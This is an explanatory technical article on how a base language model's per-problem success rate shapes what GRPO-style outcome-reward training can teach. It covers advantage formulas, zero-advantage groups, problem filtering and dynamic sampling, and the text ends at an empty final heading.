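# How the base model's success rate shapes what outcome-reward training can teach

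## What is a success rate, and how does outcome-reward training use it?

Outcome-reward training trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model is given no worked solutions to learn from. The most common form is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

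Outcome-reward training uses answers that the model itself generates, so what it can teach from a problem depends on how often the model already solves that problem. The base model is the model at the start of outcome-reward training. It may come straight from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, or developers may have already fine-tuned it on worked examples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pretrained models for mathematics and instruction-tuned models for coding, where training straight from a pretrained model tends to be unstable.

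### The success rate

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of the first token given the problem, times that of the second given the problem and the first token, and so on to the end (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). Each draw therefore affects the probabilities for all later tokens. If the model drops a minus sign in the third line of a derivation, the remaining lines build on the error. So the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next.

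The success rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer from a given model to a given problem is marked correct. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that would pass, and it depends on both the model and the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex succeeded with probability 0.9 when asked for a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

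The value of p also depends on sampling settings such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a base model solved 24% of a set of hard training problems at least once in 64 samples, and 44% with a length limit of 16,000 tokens.

Researchers can't compute p exactly because there are too many possible answers to list, so they estimate it by sampling n answers and calculating the share that pass. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses 256 answers per question, but eight or sixteen is more usual during training, and such small samples give only rough estimates. If p is 1%, all the answers in a sample of eight will fail about 92% of the time, so eight failures don't show that p is zero. This distinction matters a good deal for hard problems.

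### The verifier and its mark

The verifier is the program that marks the answers. In a typical mathematics example from Lambert, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. It writes its working and puts the result in a box, and a few lines of code extract the boxed number and compare it with the correct answer, 77. For programming, the verifier runs the model's function against unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Longer tasks work the same way. In the software-repair setting of *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), one sample is an entire attempt, in which the model inspects a code repository, edits files and submits a patch, and the verifier gives the whole attempt a single mark.

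That mark is the outcome reward. It is usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and it depends only on the final answer, so a careful derivation with a slip in its last line gets 0, while a lucky guess gets 1. (A process reward scores intermediate steps as well, or instead.) Verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Strictly, p is the chance of passing the check, so it measures correctness only as well as the check does.

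With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward on a problem is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which equals the success rate p. The stated goal of the training, to maximise expected reward over a set of problems, is therefore the same as maximising the average success rate on a single try, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains.

### The training loop

The best-known version of the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. With an outcome reward, it works as follows.

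1. **Sample.** Take a batch of problems and draw G answers to each from the current model. These G answers form a group. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per problem.
2. **Mark.** Score every answer. Those that pass are positive samples, and those that fail are negative samples.
3. **Compare.** Give each sample an advantage, which measures how much better its reward is than a baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the group's mean reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answers stand 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, before a rescaling.
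4. **Update.** Adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens of samples with a positive advantage become more probable and those of samples with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result.
5. **Repeat.** Sample again from the changed model.

The third step depends on the answers receiving different rewards. If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean (0 or 1, respectively). The answers then form a zero-advantage group, and the rewards on that problem contribute nothing to the update.

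Because of the fifth step, success rates change during training. A problem at 10% today may be at 60% after some weeks of training, and its groups will then have a quite different mix of successes and failures. Runs also return to the same problems many times. Lambert notes that instruction tuning normally makes one or two passes over the data, while this kind of training can make hundreds or thousands.

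Shao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on mathematical instructions and trained it on about 144,000 questions. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. A second neural network, trained to judge answers using examples marked by correctness, supplied the rewards. Most later work on checkable problems instead uses the verifier's mark directly as the reward.

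### Three families of method

GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method, meaning that its training samples come from the current model as it changes. REINFORCE, the oldest such method, scales each sample's effect on the update by its reward minus a baseline. The baseline reduces noise without changing the update's average direction. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a second network, which predicts the expected reward at each token and serves as the baseline. It also adds a clipping rule that stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance in the desired direction. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the second network and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, which takes much less memory. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy, though Lambert notes that recipes for reasoning models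 increasingly omit this penalty.

Rejection fine-tuning is simpler. It samples several answers to each problem (Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more in successful implementations), discards the incorrect ones and trains the model to imitate the rest, as if a person had written them. Each correct answer counts equally. In the basic, offline form, all the samples come from the starting model. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Shao and colleagues compared this with an online version, which kept drawing new samples from the current model during training. The two performed about equally early on, when the current model still resembled the starting one, but the online version did clearly better later.

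Preference training works on pairs. Its standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes two answers to the same problem, one preferred and one rejected; with an outcome reward, a correct sample and an incorrect one. For each of the two, it measures how far the model has raised or lowered the answer's probability relative to a frozen reference copy. Writing Δ for that change in log-probability, the loss on a pair is

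−log σ(β(Δ_correct − Δ_incorrect)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. DPO needs no separate reward model and normally runs offline, on a fixed set of pairs, but developers can refresh the pairs from the current model as training proceeds, which makes it online DPO. A problem that yields only correct or only incorrect samples yields no pair of this kind.

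### One try and many

The usual score on a benchmark is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. Its generalisation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem with success rate p, all k independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's success rate on a problem is p = 1%, it has about a 15% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 tries, and about a 92% chance in 256. A model that almost always fails a problem in a single-try test can therefore be likely to solve it when given many tries. The same formula gives the chance that a training group contains at least one correct answer to reinforce. At this success rate, about 85% of groups of 16 contain none.

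Putting an estimated p straight into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore use a different estimate, which has become standard. Draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out what fraction of all possible selections of k samples would include at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With 2 correct answers in 200 samples, this puts pass@100 at 75%, where the shortcut would give 63%.

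On HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 28.8%, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them, so some problems must have had success rates far below the average.

### The same average, different material

Two hypothetical models could both average 50% on a test of 100 problems, yet differ in a way that matters for training. Model A has a 50% success rate on every problem, while Model B always solves the same 50 problems and never solves the other 50.

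| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | 99.2% | 0% |

Almost every group of answers sampled from Model A includes both correct and incorrect ones, which GRPO can compare and DPO can pair. Rejection fine-tuning also finds correct answers to nearly every problem. With Model B, the answers in each group are either all correct or all incorrect, so they provide no training signal for GRPO or DPO. Rejection fine-tuning would still collect plenty of correct answers from Model B, but only for problems the model already solves every time.

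Real models fall between the two, and can be closer to B than one might expect. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports eight samples from a base model on each of 93 hard questions in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The model's pass@1 was 26.88%. It solved 11 questions every time, 32 some of the time and 50 never, for a pass@8 of 46.24%. If its success rate had been 26.88% on every question, its pass@8 would have been about 92%.

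So a large part of a problem set may offer little contrast between correct and incorrect answers at the start, and the hardest part may offer no correct answers. How far do the base model's success rates limit what outcome-reward training can teach it? Can such training ever teach the model to solve a problem that it almost never solves, or does it only increase the frequency of solutions the model could already produce?

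## How does the success rate set the size of each update?

With 0/1 rewards, GRPO uses a single number, the fraction of the group's answers that are correct, to set how strongly to raise or lower each answer's probability. This fraction, written p̂, is a rough estimate of the true success rate p.

### The advantage formulas

The mean reward of the group is p̂, so a correct answer stands 1 − p̂ above the mean and an incorrect one stands p̂ below it. GRPO then divides both numbers by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much the answers disagree. For 0/1 rewards σ = √(p̂(1 − p̂)). The division gives the two advantages that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived:

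- for a correct answer, +√((1 − p̂)/p̂)
- for an incorrect answer, −√(p̂/(1 − p̂))

In a group of eight:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so when only one of eight answers is correct, it gets seven times the push that each failure gets. Intuitively, an unusual result gets a larger push because it is further from the group's average, whether it is a success on a problem that the model usually fails or a failure on one that it usually solves. Mroueh concludes that GRPO mostly reinforces successes while the model is weak on a problem and mostly penalises failures once it is strong. That is true of individual answers, but the total upward and downward pushes are equal in every group.

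### The size of the whole update

The push on one answer is not the push on the model. To get the latter, add up the contributions of the whole group. Each answer has a score, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that this answer becomes more probable. GRPO multiplies each score by the answer's advantage and averages over the group. The correct answers make up a fraction p̂ of the group and each has the weight (1 − p̂)/σ, so together they weigh p̂(1 − p̂)/σ. Since p̂(1 − p̂) is σ², this is simply σ. The incorrect answers weigh −σ by the same arithmetic. The update from one problem is therefore

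σ × (average score of the correct answers − average score of the incorrect answers).

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this holds exactly for any group size at the first update after sampling, if clipping and the drift penalty are ignored. The bracket sets the update's direction and σ sets its strength. In a group of eight answers, σ is 0.33 when one or seven are correct and 0.50 when four are. A rare correct answer gets the largest individual push, but its group moves the model less than an evenly split group does.

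*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which omits the division by σ. Its advantages are 1 − p̂ and −p̂, and the same sum gives a total push of p̂(1 − p̂), or σ². For the three groups above, this is 0.11, 0.25 and 0.11. *DAPO* (2025) keeps the division, so its push is σ, as in GRPO, but it discards groups with σ = 0 and samples other problems in their place.

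Liu and colleagues objected to the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this bias as larger advantages for such questions than for those with a 50/50 split. That is true of the one unusual answer in a lopsided group, but not of the group as a whole. Under both methods, the total push is largest when half the answers are correct, and the division makes it fall more slowly on either side of that peak. A group with one success in eight gets 66% of the push of an even split under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) finds the same peak by counting pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A group of G answers with k correct contains k(G − k) such pairs, so a group of eight has 7 pairs with one success and 16 with four. Beliaev notes that neither argument proves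 that a 50% success rate is best for learning.

### What each weighting maximises

Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on the goal. When the model's parameters change slightly, its success rate p on a problem changes in proportion to p(1 − p), so Dr. GRPO maximizes the plain average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO with large groups instead maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reaches the same result. The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. GRPO therefore gives a gain of one percentage point at either extreme more than twice the weight of the same gain at 50%. The objective of rejection fine-tuning on freshly drawn samples is close to log p, whose slope is 1/p.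 Under this objective, a point gained at 5% counts ten times as much as one gained at 50%, and gains on easy problems get no extra weight.

For a single problem these goals are the same, because each rises with p. They differ only in how they trade success on one problem against success on another, and a model that solved every problem would maximise all three. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed goals to the plain success rate.

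Bay and Yearick estimated how much the division matters on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would get 24.7% of the total push under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. With groups of eight the gap shrinks to 17.0% against 14.3%, because in many groups at the extremes all eight answers get the same reward. The figures for groups of eight come from a simulation in which each of 6,000 problems had its own single parameter. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that began hardest had reached a mean success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation leaves out how progress on one problem can help or harm another in a language model, which uses the same parameters for every problem.

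In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compared weightings in language models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, on programming, mathematics and software repair. They used weights of the form p(1 − p)^α, which are largest at p = 1/(1 + α), so changing α moves the peak. Concentrating on success rates between 25% and 40% gave the highest pass@100. So the best peak for solving more problems within many tries seems to be somewhat below one half.

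### How often a group has no advantage

When all G answers agree, σ is zero and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a small constant to σ so that the program doesn't divide zero by zero.) All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a zero-advantage group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
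| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% or 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this formula to find the success rate below which most groups carry no signal. This threshold is about 8% for groups of eight and about 1% for groups of 64. Larger groups require more sampling but help a lot at moderately low success rates. At p = 0 or p = 1, group size makes no difference.

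*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a case at the far end of the table. A base model with about a billion parameters answered only 0.08% of grade-school problems correctly when given a bare instruction, although 62.6% of its responses had the required format. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would be all wrong, and a 200-step run would yield about 40 useful groups out of 6,400. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which the formula predicts that about 80% of groups would be useful. Both calculations assume that every problem has the average success rate, and fewer groups will be useful if some problems are much harder than others. Even so, changing only the prompt greatly improved the prospects for training. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks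 when given the plain question and 0.0% with the prompt template from DeepSeek's R1 work.

On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have no advantage, as would 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the calculated 44%. For 11.2% of the problems, Llama's 64 attempts all failed or all succeeded. Bay and Yearick count these problems as beyond the reach of any group size, but some would yield a mixed group with more attempts, because a problem with a 1% success rate produces 64 failures in a row more than half the time.

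Small groups also distort the advantages when they do contain a success. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, among groups with mixed results, GRPO's estimate of the advantage is too low on very hard problems and too high on very easy ones. Suppose p is 1% and one answer in a group of eight is correct. The group's success rate is 12.5%, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65, while the true success rate would give it 9.95. Bay and Yearick measure the combined loss from this distortion and from zero-advantage groups. At p = 50%, eleven samples are enough for 95% of the average push that a very large group would give. At p = 5%, reaching 95% takes 69 samples, and a group of eight gets only 54%.

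### What "no signal" means

A zero advantage removes the reward from the update, but other terms may remain. One is the drift penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and its frozen reference copy. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the push on each token as the advantage term minus β(1 − u), where u is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. When the advantage is zero, only the second part remains, and it pulls the token's probability back towards the reference model's value. A batch containing only zero-advantage groups would therefore slightly undo earlier training. At the first step, the model and the reference are identical, so u equals 1 and the second part is also zero. Dr. GRPO and DAPO drop the penalty, so under them a zero-advantage group contributes nothing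 to the update. The model can still get better at that group's problem, because updates from other problems change the same parameters.

*EFRame* (2025) warns that if training also rewards length or format, those rewards dominate when all the answers are equally right or wrong. Dividing by σ makes this worse. If all eight answers are wrong and four earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short, σ is only 0.005, and the advantages are nearly +1 and −1, as large as those for an even split between right and wrong.

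The zero itself comes from using the group's own mean as the baseline. Other baselines give different results for the same eight answers. Before any rescaling, the advantages would be as follows, taking 0.4 as an example of a batch's mean reward and 0.3 as an example of a learned prediction:

| Baseline | All eight wrong | All eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO, Dr. GRPO) | 0 | 0 |
| None (plain REINFORCE) | 0 | +1 |
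| Mean of the whole batch, 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Prediction by a second network (as in PPO), 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

Plain REINFORCE reinforces the answers in an all-correct group and makes no update from an all-wrong one, while a batch-wide or learned baseline gives both groups nonzero advantages. In PPO, these advantages shrink as the value network learns to predict the reward. Once it predicts 0 for a problem that the model always fails, the advantages for that problem return to zero. *AAPO* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) produces nonzero advantages in another way, by adding to each advantage a margin for how much the answer's reward exceeds that of an answer from the reference model.

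These additional pushes carry less information than they seem to. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so making one answer less likely makes the others more likely, and the average score over the model's own answers is zero. If every possible answer is wrong and each gets a push of −0.4, the pushes cancel on average, leaving only noise from the random sampling of answers. Decugis and colleagues show that with any fixed baseline, the expected update is still p(1 − p) times the difference between correct and incorrect scores. The choice of baseline can change how varied the model's answers remain, but it can't steer the model toward a correct answer when there are none.

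### An earlier result on vanishing gradients

The problem predates GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected update for an input is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is now the standard deviation of the reward over all the model's possible answers. The constant depends on the answer length and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The bound holds however low the average reward is, so a model that is bad at a task can still get almost no update. It also holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. For 0/1 rewards, the expected update shrinks faster than the bound requires, with σ², or p(1 − p). GRPO divides by σ, so its expected update shrinks only with σ, but this still falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

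Training can fail on such inputs even when the model doesn't have to find a good answer by sampling. Razin and colleagues tested this with small classification tasks, where they could calculate the expected update exactly. They first trained models to spread their probability over certain labels, then rewarded a label outside that set for some of the inputs. Reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on those inputs in any reasonable time, whereas imitation of the right label did so quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time proportional to at least 1/σ², while imitation needs time proportional only to the logarithm of 1/σ. At low success rates, σ² is roughly proportional to p, so halving the success rate about doubles the minimum time for reinforcement learning.

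Three of the seven text-generation datasets tested also had many inputs with near-zero σ and low reward. Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for randomness all failed to help on these three. The optimiser Adam didn't solve the problem either, though it rescales updates automatically. It enlarges the update of the whole batch, so an input that contributed almost nothing to that update still contributes almost nothing afterwards. The language models were small by current standards (GPT-2 and T5-base), and most of the rewards were graded scores, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on either.

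### How the picture moves during training

As p changes, so does everything computed from it. Mroueh follows this process with an idealised form of GRPO in which each round finds the best possible trade-off between the advantages and the KL penalty. That optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for every correct answer by exp(A₊/β) and for every incorrect answer by exp(A₋/β), where A₊ and A₋ are the two advantages from the previous round, and then rescales so that the total is 1. The gap between A₊ and A₋ is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The odds of success after round n are therefore

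p_n/(1 − p_n) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) × exp(1/(β√(p_(n−1)(1 − p_(n−1))))),

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate. (Mroueh also adds a small constant under the root.) The exponential is always greater than 1, so any value at which the process settles lies above p_ref. With β = 1 and a start at 20%, for example, the success rate jumps to 75% and then settles near 68%. If p_ref is 0, the odds are 0 and multiplication leaves them there.

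Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with β = 0.1 and drew 50 samples for each of the 1,319 test questions. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, but among the few questions that Mroueh tracked individually, those that started at zero barely improved. The overall gain is in the direction the theory predicts but is far smaller. At β = 0.1, each round should multiply the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which would bring almost any problem with a nonzero success rate close to 100%. Real training takes small steps from few samples, and the test questions were not used in training. The result therefore supports the claim that GRPO amplifies existing success, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

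Correct answers also produce smaller updates as the model improves. When the model goes from one correct answer in eight to seven in eight on a problem, the advantage of a correct answer falls from 2.65 to 0.38, and at eight in eight it is zero. Zhou and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B when they compared the model before training with the model after 240 steps on MATH. By then most answers had small positive advantages, while the remaining failures were rare and had large negative ones. Easy questions improved quickly and stopped contributing, while hard questions improved slowly because the chance that a group of G answers contains a correct one is only about G × p when the success rate p is small.

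*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that zero-advantage groups occurred in 58.8% of 16,882 steps in a run on MATH with eight answers per group. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. Xiong and colleagues found that the share of zero advantages sometimes approached 100% late in training. In the DAPO experiments, the proportion of all-correct problems kept rising, so fewer problems shaped each update and the updates became noisier.

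A high share of zero-advantage groups can have opposite causes, however. In the DAPO runs, the share grew because the model had mastered more of its training problems. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* describes a run in which the success rate was so low that, at the worst point, 85% of groups had zero advantage and the model had almost stopped learning. Developers have to count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately to tell the two causes apart.

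## Should problems that are always or never solved be dropped from training?

Leaving a zero-advantage group out of an update loses no signal from the reward, but dropping the problem from training also removes the chance to learn from it later. A model that fails a problem eight times today may solve it once in eight tries next week, and hard problems are often the ones developers most want it to learn. Identifying which problems to drop can also take a lot of compute, because the surest way to find out whether a problem gets both right and wrong answers is to generate them, and generation is a major part of the compute used in this kind of training.

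To handle problems that are always or never solved, developers filter the problem set once before training, discard zero-advantage groups and draw replacements, predict which problems will produce both right and wrong answers, or give hard problems more samples. Many comparisons measure progress per training step. A method that discards half of the answers it generates can then look twice as fast even if it generates just as many answers in total, so comparisons should report gains per step and gains per answer separately.

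### Filtering the problem set once

To filter once, developers sample several answers to each problem from a chosen model and keep the problems where the share of passing answers is within a band such as 20% to 80%. Training then uses this reduced set throughout.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with filtering during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,100 worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. For the offline filter, they measured success rates with either the fine-tuned model or the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the online filter, they used the current model's 16 answers and kept sampling problems until 16 fell within the band.

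| Filter | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Offline, 20–80%, measured with the starting model | 26.3% |
| Offline, 20–80%, measured with the larger model | 28.4% |
| Online, any mixed group | 27.3% |
| Online, 20–80% | 29.8% |
| Online, 30–70% | 30.1% |
| Online, 40–60% | 29.9% |

The offline filter based on the starting model's own success rates gained nothing, while the online filter with the same band gained 3.5 points, probably because success rates go out of date as the model trains. Bae and colleagues tested other models on the batches that the online filter had selected during training. The model in training got about half of the answers right throughout, as the filter ensured. The starting model did steadily worse on the later batches, so a filter fixed at the start would have removed many of those problems. The larger model's success rate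 on the batches was between those of the starting model and the fully trained model, which may be why its ratings made a better fixed filter.

The smaller differences in the table mean little. AIME, a set of competition problems, has only thirty questions, so one more correct answer raises the 3B model's AIME score by 3.3 points and its five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. Removing only all-wrong groups gave 24.9% and removing only all-right groups gave 24.2%, both worse than no filter, yet removing both gave 27.3%. GRPO's arithmetic doesn't obviously explain that pattern, so it may well be noise. However, a test with Qwen2.5-7B gave the same ordering for no filter (39.6%), keeping any mixed group (39.9%) and keeping only the 30–70% band (41.8%).

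Permanent removal is safer for easy problems than for hard ones, because success rates mostly rise during training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes ScaleRL, a recipe that tracks each problem's success rate and permanently removes any problem that reaches 90%. ScaleRL also leaves zero-advantage groups out of the loss.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which works as follows.

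1. Draw a batch of problems and generate G answers to each.
2. Discard every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong.
3. Put the remaining groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups for a full batch, return to the first step with more problems.
5. Once the buffer is full, update the model.

Every update then uses the same number of mixed groups, however many problems the model has mastered. If a problem's group goes unused, the problem stays in the problem set and can be sampled again later, so its difficulty is remeasured each time.

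The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 512 problems per batch and 16 answers to each. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 42% with four other changes, then to 50% with dynamic sampling. Because dynamic sampling came last, the eight-point gain is its effect on top of the other changes. Its effect alone could be larger or smaller.

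*DAPO* doesn't give the total number of answers generated, so the gain per answer is unknown. It reports that dynamic sampling needed more answers but fewer training steps, and that overall training time hardly changed. In a system that waits for every answer before updating, a few very long answers take up most of the generation time, so extra answers of ordinary length add little delay, though they still use computing power.

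If a share s of groups has zero advantage, getting one useful group requires generating 1/(1 − s) groups on average. Bay and Yearick calculated a share of 44% for Big-Math with groups of eight, which works out to 1.8 groups generated for each useful one. The waste is much greater with small groups. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports two runs with groups of four that discarded zero-advantage groups without replacing them. Each iteration generated 1,152 answers, and at the last recorded iteration one run kept 432 and the other kept 240. Replacing the discarded groups would have multiplied the number of answers generated by about 2.7 in the first run and 4.8 in the second.

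Stricter bands require even more sampling. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, training with the 40–60% band beat plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the steps, but filling each batch took so many extra answers that training could take longer overall. Much of the extra sampling is needed because suitable problems miss the band by chance. With 16 answers per problem, a problem whose true success rate is exactly 50% has a measured rate between 40% and 60% only 55% of the time. Its measured rate falls between 30% and 70% about 92% of the time, so the wider band discards far fewer suitable problems.

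Discarding groups also doesn't always make training on hard problems stable. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that included a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness. When the model occasionally found a correct answer to a hard problem, training became unstable and the outputs grew increasingly random. Excluding zero-advantage groups from the penalty and bonus reduced the instability, but training was most stable when both terms were removed entirely.

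### Predicting which groups will be mixed

Accurately predicting which problems will always or never be solved would avoid generating groups only to discard them. *SPEED-RL* (2025) uses a low-compute statistical test to estimate which problems are of middling difficulty, and reports that training ran two to six times faster in wall-clock time. Other methods use past results. *ThinkPrior* (2026) describes one that skips problems at random, with probabilities based on their earlier rewards, and another that keeps an estimate of each problem's success rate.

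At the start of training, there are no past results to use for choosing problems. *ThinkPrior* points out that collecting them uses up part of the training budget, often on groups that teach nothing. Later, estimates based on past results lag behind the model's current success rate. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) addresses both weaknesses with a small predictor that covers all the problems, so a result on one problem also updates the forecast for others. Relying on past results can also mean dropping a problem after a few failures and never noticing when it becomes solvable. *LEEPS* (2026) therefore reserves part of each batch for problems whose usefulness is uncertain, although this produces some additional zero-advantage groups.

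Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, try to predict which problems will give mixed groups later in training. They first run a short trial of the same training, called a probe, on 512 randomly chosen problems. They then sample four answers to every problem from both the base model and the probe model. A problem's score is the chance of a mixed group at the probe model's success rate, multiplied by the fall in the chance of an all-wrong group between the two models. With groups of eight, a problem that goes from 5% to 20% scores 0.412. One that goes from 55% to 92% scores only 0.001, although its success rate rises more, because its groups were already rarely all wrong and will soon be all correct. The main run draws high-scoring problems more often but gives every problem some chance.

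The main comparison trained Qwen3-1.7B on 17,398 mathematics problems for eight passes. Plain GRPO sampled a group of eight answers per problem in each pass, or about 1.1 million answers in total. The accuracies are averages over six benchmarks and three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Mixed share of generated groups | Groups generated per update, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 37.7% | 45.8% | 1.00 |
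| Dynamic sampling | 38.5% | 47.1% | 1.48 |
| Probe-based weights | 39.5% | 60.7% | 1.02 |
| Both | 40.1% | 62.8% | 1.23 |

The last column leaves out the answers needed for the one-time probe and scoring, which equal 14.7% of the answers in the main run. The probe-weighted run matched plain GRPO's best accuracy after 68.5% of the training steps. Including the probe and scoring, it needed about 85% as many answers as the full GRPO run, so it saved nearly a third of the steps but only about 15% of the answers.

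Dynamic sampling gained 0.8 points while generating at least 1.48 times as many answers. Unlike DAPO's version, the one in this test retries the same problem up to four more times before giving up on it for that step. The figure of 1.48 looks too low, because with that rule and a mixed share of 47.1%, each problem must use at least 1.7 groups on average.

To check whether the score adds anything to the base model's success rate, Ellison and colleagues divided the problems into thirds by success rate, split each third by score, and trained on each half separately. In the hardest third, the two halves started with the same average success rate, but training on the high-scoring half reached 40.1% and training on the low-scoring half reached 32.8%. So problems that the base model solves equally rarely can differ a lot in how much they teach. Surprisingly, 40.1% is also higher than the probe-weighted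 run reached with the full set, which is about six times as large, though that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

On problems that the base model already solved at least 80% of the time, the weights did not improve accuracy, which was 73.9% with them and 74.2% without. The scores also go out of date during training. Their rank correlation with freshly calculated scores fell from 0.84 a quarter of the way through to 0.61 at the end. Weights from the 1.7B model raised a 4B model from 48.1% to 49.0%, less than the 49.7% it reached with its own weights.

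### Giving hard problems more samples

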